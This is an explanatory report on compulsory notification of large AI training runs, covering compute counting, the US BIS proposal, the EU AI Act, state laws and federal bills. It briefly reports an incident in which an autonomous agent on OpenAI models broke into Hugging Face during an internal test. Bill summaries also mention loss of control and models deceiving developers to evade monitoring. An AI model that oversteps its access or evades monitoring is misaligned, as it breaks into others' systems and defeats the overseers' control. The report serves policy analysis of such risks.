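# Mandatory notification of large AI training runs: what governments learn from it and what they miss

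## What a training run is and how its size is counted

Mandatory notification legally requires AI developers to tell a government when they plan, are carrying out or have finished training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Training happens in data centres that developers own or rent, so without this requirement governments have usually learned of a new model from the company's public announcement. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists required reporting by developers and cloud companies among the ways to give policymakers "visibility", the ability to track and assess how companies develop and use advanced AI. The threshold is typically a number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

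### From text to a working model

A language model is a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The developer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pre-training repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The resulting model holds a great deal of information about language and the world, but because it is trained to continue text, it doesn't reliably do what a user asks.

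Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is an old model, but it makes a good worked example because Meta, unlike most developers, published its numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Most of the pre-training used passages of about 8,000 tokens. For roughly the last 800 billion tokens, Meta switched to much longer passages so that the model could handle long documents.

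Post-training followed in six rounds. In each round, people compared pairs of answers from recent versions of the model and marked the better one. The team trained the model to imitate good answers and to favour the kind people preferred. The team also added tool use and safety measures at this stage, and saw large gains in coding and reasoning.

For a long time post-training used little compute compared with pre-training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, make what they call an educated guess that one of Llama's post-training steps, in which the model learns from example answers, used about 1% of the pre-training total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also put the usual share at around 1%. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics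 model. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Erben and colleagues put its post-training share at about 20%. They add that they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier. The 1% figure therefore describes the models of 2024 and isn't a reliable estimate for later ones.

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the developer runs the model to produce answers, which is called inference. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with training, though a popular model produces a great many of them. Training compute does not include inference for customers.

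### Why a large run needs a cluster

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on H100s, chips that NVIDIA designs for AI work. In practice, each chip performed about 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a single chip would have taken roughly 3,000 years to finish pre-training.

Memory is a constraint too. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training also needs a lot of memory for working data. A standard server has eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes, so it could not hold even the parameters.

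Meta's engineers therefore divided the model's layers into 16 successive stages in the main configuration and spread each stage over eight chips, so one complete pass through the model used 128 chips. They ran 128 such groups side by side on different text, for a total of 16,384 chips. After every step, the groups had to pool their corrections before any group could start the next one. Because of this constant exchange, the chips need very fast links and developers like to keep them close together. The cluster Meta used had about 24,000 chips in a single data-centre building.

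One failed chip can force a restart of the whole job, and over a 54-day stretch the team counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned. When all the chips paused or resumed together, the building's power draw could change by tens of megawatts. Clusters have kept growing despite these problems. According to Erben and colleagues, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an earlier type of chip, and in July 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI became the first to reach 100,000 H100s in one installation.

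Before the final run, Meta's team trained a series of small models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. The most compute-intensive of these used about 1/3,800 as much compute as the final run. For each compute budget, the team looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text. They fitted a curve to the results and extended it to the compute budget for the final run, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The final run was very close to both figures. The team chose the model's size to fit a compute budget it already had, and this order matters for notification.

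Developers also spend money early, because they have to secure chips, buildings and electricity before training can start. The trade outlet The Stack noted that in April 2024, three months before the release, Meta raised its projected capital spending for the year by up to $10 billion to speed up its AI infrastructure (presumably for later models more than for this one). Erben and colleagues infer from sums like these that a developer must know roughly how large a run will be before it begins. Companies publish little about how they plan, but the inference is unlikely to be far wrong.

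### Counting from the model

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for speed, which causes confusion. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP per second to the reading on its speedometer. In Heim and Koessler's example, an A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so a week at full speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

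A developer can count the operations in a run from the design of the model. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, four operations more. That makes six operations per parameter for every token of training text:

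training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B this gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure Meta published. The match would be more impressive if one could be sure that Meta's team hadn't used the same formula. A better check is the detailed count that Erben and colleagues cite, which includes the work the formula leaves out, chiefly the extra cost of relating tokens to one another in long passages. It comes to 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. By the same rule GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3.15 × 10^23; *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Meta's run was some 120 times larger.

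Researchers still rely on the rule. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it the standard approximation and uses it to compare about a dozen openly available models. However, the rule has to be applied carefully in a couple of cases.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The formula should therefore include only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, would need 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. That is below the EU's threshold. Using the full trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above both thresholds.

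The formula can also miss most of the computation when a model generates its own training data. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the computation. The same difficulty arises with language models trained by reinforcement learning, which try a problem many times and train on the attempts that worked. Erben and colleagues would include the computation used to generate such data, because the data depends on the model's current state and is of little use for training other models. They would exclude trial runs that the developer abandons.

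### Counting from the chips

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of the peak achieved × training time in seconds

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's documents, and it is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. One edition of the H100 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024) lists 2,000 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit number format commonly used in training. According to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a technique that sets half the parameters to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them, and the speed is half as high without it. Another edition gives the more exact figure of 1,979 trillion. For ordinary training the right number is half of that, about 989 trillion, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

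No cluster reaches its peak. Chips wait for data from memory, and some calculations can't begin until others finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, and Meta's team reports 38% to 43%. With 100,000 H100s at 40%, the cluster performs

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and passes 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. It passes 10^25 in about three. The share of peak is the soft spot in this calculation. At 20% the same cluster would take 58 days to reach 10^26, and at 60% fewer than 20. Still, Erben and colleagues say that large runs usually last two to four months, so a cluster of this size would cross the higher threshold in a normal run even if its engineers did a rather poor job.

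The method works for Meta's run too. The 16,384 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need 67 days of uninterrupted work to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta's team says that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time, so the run took at most 75 days. Meta's announcement said it had used so many chips to get results in a reasonable amount of time, which seems to have meant about two and a half months.

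Counting from the model requires the developer to disclose the model's architecture and the amount of training text, which companies tend to guard. Counting from the chips requires less sensitive information and covers everything the cluster did, whatever the training technique, but it can't separate different kinds of work done on the same chips. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures, partly so that a regulator can compare them.

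### Why lawmakers use this measure

A regulator that wants to identify which models deserve attention before the public can use them needs a measure that is available by then. Heim and Koessler review the alternatives to training compute and find that most of them are available too late or are too hard to obtain. Testing what a model can do requires a trained model, counting its users requires a released one, and nobody has a dependable way to quantify risk. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, either from the model size and amount of text they have already chosen or from the number of chips they have set aside and for how many weeks.

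Compute also tracks cost, since every operation takes chip time and electricity. A high threshold therefore excludes university groups and small firms. The final text of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, made this link explicit by covering models above 10^26 operations only if the computation had cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a fixed threshold in operations alone will cover more and more developers with modest budgets as the cost of computation falls.

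Outsiders may also be able to check the count. Sastry and colleagues point out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control, while computing hardware is physical, with thousands of specialised chips housed in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without reading the customer's code or data, and those two figures are most of what the chip-based count requires. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU's AI Act gives governments the legal authority to demand these records.

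Training compute is worth counting because larger runs tend to produce more capable models, though critics doubt how far that still holds. Heim and Koessler, who defend the measure, call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They want it used as a first filter, with closer examination to decide what a developer must do. The case for compute thresholds comes largely from one circle of researchers. Lennart Heim is an author of all four policy studies cited here, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among four independent studies would.

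## What developers must tell governments, and when

Governments have designed two schemes to learn of a large training run before or soon after it starts. The American scheme, which President Biden ordered in 2023, produced only one survey and a proposed rule. The European one has applied since August 2025. Newer American laws and bills mostly use the 10^26 threshold to decide which companies they cover, and then require something other than notice of a training run: safety plans, risk summaries, incident reports, or little more than a name and address.

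| Instrument | Trigger | When the report is due | What it contains | Status, early December 2026 | Notice of a run's start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and the BIS proposal | A run above 10^26 FLOP, or a very large cluster, under way or planned within six months | Quarterly; answers to follow-up questions within 30 days | The activity; then security, ownership of weights and red-team results | Order revoked in January 2025, with no final rule by then | Yes, usually in advance |
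| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will reach it | Evidence about the threshold; optional arguments against classification | In force | Yes in effect, if the developer intends to market the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Signing the code and having a model with systemic risk | Safety framework within four weeks of the notice; model report by release | Risk assessments, test results, safeguards | In operation, voluntary | No |
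| California SB 53 | A run above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Risks from internal use; safety incidents | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Registration from November 2026; incidents within 72 hours | Company registration; safety incidents | Main duties begin on 1 January 2027 | No |
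| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | A system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | When the Energy Department asks | Code, training data, weights and other details | Not enacted | No |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A run above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for richer companies | Internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Company registration, risk summaries, incidents | Not enacted; under revision | No |
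| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Training that costs over $100 million, and $500 million in yearly earnings from the system | Incidents within 15 days | Safety incidents | Not enacted | No |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Frontier models | Evaluators' findings of imminent risk within 72 hours | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incidents | A draft, not enacted | No |

### The American scheme of 2023 and 2024

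Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broad model with at least tens of billions of parameters that does well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Nobody can confirm what a model can do before it exists, so the order used training compute as a stand-in until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

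Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second and network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100 chips running at their ordinary 16-bit speed, roughly six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

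The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, turned the order into a proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. BIS kept the speed threshold for clusters and raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits a second. It told companies to count speed without sparsity, a feature that doubles the figure on a chip's datasheet. But it didn't specify a number format, and at the H100's 8-bit speed, about 50,000 chips would have reached the speed threshold.

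Under the proposal, a company would have checked each quarter whether it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. If so, it would have emailed BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

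For a run planned well ahead, BIS would have received the first email three to six months before the start. A run arranged quickly could have started before BIS heard about it. If a developer had decided on 20 April to begin training on 1 June, its next report would have been due on 15 July. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of peak would have passed 10^26 operations about two weeks before that deadline. Such haste would be unusual, but a company that already had a cluster could probably manage it.

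The email itself would have told BIS very little beyond the activity that made the company reportable. The answers to the questions were to supply the substance. BIS had to ask about four subjects:

- training activities under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy and run), and the security measures protecting them;
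- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company did in response;
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

When BIS explained the rule, it listed four dangers on which it wanted test results: easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The list was a minimum, and BIS could have added to it, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, pointed out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). Bullock described the resulting powers as extremely broad, and thought the agency would learn something from the practice of collecting and interpreting the answers.

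Once a company had reported, it would have had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report before the duty lapsed. The proposal covered American citizens, residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, as well as anyone located in the United States. It did not cover a Chinese or French company training models in its own country, or the smaller biological models, which BIS planned to survey separately.

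BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the trigger was a single "training run" above 10^26 operations, and BIS did not specify whether a company should add the operations used in pre-training to those used in the post-training that followed. This mattered less in 2024, when post-training was usually a small fraction of the total, than it would now.

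The reporting burden looks light. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or two weeks of one person's working time. The agency also noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so the reports would have been mostly about future models.

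Congress had passed no law about AI training runs, so BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president collect information from companies, including for studies of what American industry can supply. BIS argued that the military would soon depend on these models and needed to know how many companies were building them, how reliable the models were and how well their makers protected them.

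Critics replied that this stretched an emergency law. Bullock reports that the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, made the argument in its comment on the rule, and that several prominent Republicans had earlier made it against the order itself. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries (including one on artificial intelligence in 1994), whereas the new reports would have continued indefinitely. No court ever had to rule on the legal objection, but Bullock thought the policy objection reasonable and the legal one weak, because the statute is broadly worded and defines national defence to include such things as critical infrastructure and energy.

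The companies didn't contest the principle of mandatory reporting. Anthropic asked for two reports a year instead of four, more time to answer, and careful handling of the information it sent. OpenAI asked for standard questions limited to national security, and for restrictions on how the government could use the answers.

Bullock expected reporting to last unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before BIS had issued a final rule, and the quarterly reports never began. On 26 January 2024, however, BIS had sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified, and according to the Federal Register notice, it collected information on the subjects listed in the order. The Defense Production Act makes such answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.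 The notice doesn't give the number of companies that replied.

The United States government has once compelled AI developers to describe their large training runs, through a survey. The survey reached companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already knew about, which is easier than discovering a run nobody had mentioned.

### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act places its notification duty on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other software can build on. The Act classifies such a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities." Article 51 presumes a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

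The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted clause makes this an early-warning duty. A cluster of 100,000 H100s passes 10^25 operations in about three days, so a company that waited until then and used its full two weeks would report on about the seventeenth day of the run. A company that reported when it knew the model would pass the threshold would do so at the planning stage.

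Like Erben and colleagues, the Act's preamble assumes that developers can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission went further, expecting providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. The Commission can therefore receive the notice before the run starts or a few days into it. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, which the EU's Court of Justice could overrule.

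The total includes more kinds of computation than in the BIS proposal. The preamble counts all computation used to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A model could therefore cross the threshold during post-training, months after its main run finished. The guidelines allow developers to estimate the total from the model's design or from the chips and their running time. They also treat a company that adapts somebody else's model as a provider in its own right if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

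In the notice, the provider only has to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means giving an estimate of compute and explaining how it arrived at that figure. Article 52 does not require a start date, the location of the cluster, security arrangements or test results. The provider may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission is not convinced, the classification stands.

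If the Commission learns of an unreported model with systemic risk, it may designate the model as such. It may also designate other models using criteria in an annex to the Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation after six months.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first list. A complete list would be valuable to outsiders because the notices are not public.

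The Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the AI Act in 2026, seems to have left the two-week duty unchanged. The Commission's online text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the package added or changed, and it marks none in Article 52. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on these models a year later.

Governments get fuller information under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that gives companies a recognised way to show they meet the Act's requirements. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to finish a safety framework, its general plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, within four weeks of its Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before release. It sends the framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, within five working days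 of adopting it. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must also send a model report with its risk assessment, test results and safeguards. In some cases it may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

Signatories also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms to health, rights or property. If everything works, the AI Office hears of a model around the start of training, learns how the company manages risk some weeks later, and sees what the model itself can do at about the time customers get it.

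### Does the European duty reach a model under test?

Despite this timetable, a developer could argue that a model in training, or in the months of testing afterwards, isn't yet subject to the AI Act. The Act regulates products, and most of its duties apply to what companies put on the European market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before marketing them.

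The text of the EU AI Act also supports the view that some duties apply before a model is released. Article 52 expressly applies when someone knows that a model will meet the threshold, which would make little sense if no duties applied until release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The July 2025 guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run.

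In October 2026 a Commission official said that the rules are not applied while a model is being tested, unless the model has effects outside the test. That exception has a basis in Article 2, whose exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The official's reading is narrower than one might expect from the guidelines, and it does not bind a court.

The events of July 2026 show how much could depend on that exception. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that during an internal OpenAI test, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Under the official's reading, the rules would not have applied to the test until the agent got out, when the incident was already in progress.

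The remark does not necessarily remove the duty to notify early. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe knows that it will pass the threshold and become a provider, so the most natural way to reconcile the provisions is to require it to notify on time and take on most other duties at release. The duty is less clear for a model meant only for the company's own use. The Act defines a provider partly as someone who puts a model on the market, and its preamble exempts purely internal use that is not essential to serving outside customers and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer could train a very large model, use it to speed up its own research and argue that it never had to notify the EU.

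### State laws: who trains, and what goes wrong

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect at the start of 2026, does not require developers to notify anyone before a large training run or when it starts. The law does cover a company from the first day of such a run, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

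Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Two other kinds of report go only to the state. The large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

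The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the bill, before enactment, had the same 15-day limit and the same confidential sharing of internal assessments. Anthropic supported the bill but said it would prefer federal rules.

The internal-use summaries are the nearest thing in American law to a warning about unreleased models. They come after training, once staff are using a model, and cover the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack reproduces the definition of such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. If a developer leaves a trained model unused, or judges that using it adds no such risk, the summary might reveal hardly anything about it.

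New York's RAISE Act takes full effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers have had to register with the state since November 2026. Registration identifies the companies but not their training runs. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than California allows.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as a frontier model safety bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes whose subjects a federal bill would take over. It lists those subjects as transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Nothing in that description suggests that SB 315 requires notice before training.

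### Federal bills: information on request, or on registration

Congress has not replaced the system that Trump revoked. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the first bill to give a federal agency compulsory access to large models. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up an evaluation programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

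The bill would require far more information than BIS proposed to collect. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and other details when the Energy Secretary asked for them. Companies that released a system without complying would face a fine of $1 million a day. But officials can only request a model's weights if they know the model exists, and the bill has no quarterly forecast or two-week rule to alert them. It does make release conditional on taking part, so a developer would have to come forward before deployment at the latest.

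Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It resembles SB 53 with a federal regulator added. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The wording is slightly awkward for a run in progress, since the bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much compute. The drafters presumably meant to cover a company from the start of a run intended to exceed the threshold.

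Beyond this lowest tier, the duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding three years. It would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later. After that deadline, it could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration.

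The registration contains the company's names, addresses, principal owners and three contact people, but not the number, size or dates of its training runs, even though the requirement looks like a licence to train. The Commerce Department would learn from a first registration that a company had begun at least one run above the threshold, perhaps three months earlier. It would not learn of a second or third run, because the company renews only once a year or when its details change. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year, which is small for companies that have spent a billion dollars.

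Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks of internal use every three months. They could propose another schedule, but unlike in California, the regulator would have to agree to it. All frontier developers would report critical incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. These include theft of model weights and loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and points to a greater risk of catastrophe.

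Companies would have to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. If a company released a model confidentially for security reasons, it could delay publication and send the report to the Under Secretary instead. It could also redact trade secrets from the public version, as long as it gave the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

The bill adds a stricter reporting requirement for the largest companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor could see unredacted records and systems, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. It would quite likely know about a training run in progress. The bill requires the reports to assess the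 company's risk management but does not require them to list training runs.

The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If better methods made smaller runs more dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Anthropic has circulated its own proposal, the AEGIS Act. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that it would require developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish transparency reports for new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would periodically examine companies and models. The reported duties do not include notifying the government that training has begun.

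Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its thresholds by training cost and revenue instead of by number of operations. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so it would normally fall outside the bill during training and its first months of use. Operators would have to report incidents within 15 days.

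Lieu's bill has the same problem as the European rules, but it is more severe. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not have required a report of it.

### Who could halt a model

The bills differ more over the power to stop a model than over what developers must report. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department influence over release. Reason's account describes testing and approval before deployment, and quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calling it "a federally mandated veto point". Legisletter's summary describes a weaker requirement, under which nobody may deploy a system unless its developer complies with the rules on taking part. Even without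 a requirement to pass, an agency that can keep asking for more material can delay a release for a long time. On either account, the bill would restrict deployment but let training go ahead.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

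Because the power extends to development, it could in principle stop a training run. But the Secretary would have to learn about the run some other way, from an assessor (who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours), an incident report, a whistleblower or the press.

Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide whether to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says the Commerce Department could only ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension. The risk would have to be imminent, involve more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal department or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Bullock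 called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has an interest in the question. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that American export controls led the company to suspend access to two of its models from 12 June 2026 until 1 July.

Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies would have to keep the technical means to comply. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, the highest in any of these bills.

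### What Congress might still do

None of the federal bills has become law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. On 19 November Trahan instead released an outline of a revised bill. The original bill would have displaced state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The revision would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), which noted on 29 November that the full text had not been released. Lieu wants his own bill passed before the session ends. Any bill not passed by early January lapses with the outgoing Congress, and its sponsors have to start again.

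They will have a friendlier legislature. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Some Republicans are interested too. In the outgoing Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risk with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

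The president is the main obstacle to a federal notification requirement. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry. His administration has preferred arrangements such as its June executive order, in which it requested early access to models, and a voluntary accord with company heads in September. Unless Congress passes a requirement over the winter, an American company that starts a run of 10^26 operations in early 2027 will have no federal duty to report it. The company will have to notify the European Commission if it plans to sell the model in Europe.

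## Four views of what notification is worth

The European duty to notify has applied for little more than a year and the American one never took effect, so the debate over the value of these notices has little experience to draw on. Much of the debate dates from 2024, when BIS was collecting comments on its proposal and California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Some people want early notice for its own sake. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, objected that compute thresholds measure the wrong thing. Others want governments to monitor companies instead of models, or oppose compulsory reports altogether. Another group thinks a notice is far from enough unless the government can also inspect a model and refuse it. Each position depends on a factual claim that its supporters mostly take for granted.

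### Early notice is valuable in itself

The case for notification begins with the fact that a developer knows what it is building, how the tests went and what nearly went wrong, while officials usually find out later, if at all. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not deal with general-purpose models at all. Public records don't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database has more than 2,000 reports of harm from deployed systems, but it leaves out near misses and dangers that a developer can foresee.

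On this account, reporting lets officials and other developers learn about a risk from one company's experience before they meet it themselves. It also shows policymakers enough of the technology to write sensible rules and ask for the resources they need to act. A developer that has to report its safety tests has more reason to do them well and less reason to rush, particularly if outside experts can check its claims. Kolt and colleagues expect the less cautious developers to spend more on safety and to copy what the better ones do. They hope that reporting will become as ordinary in AI as it is in aviation.

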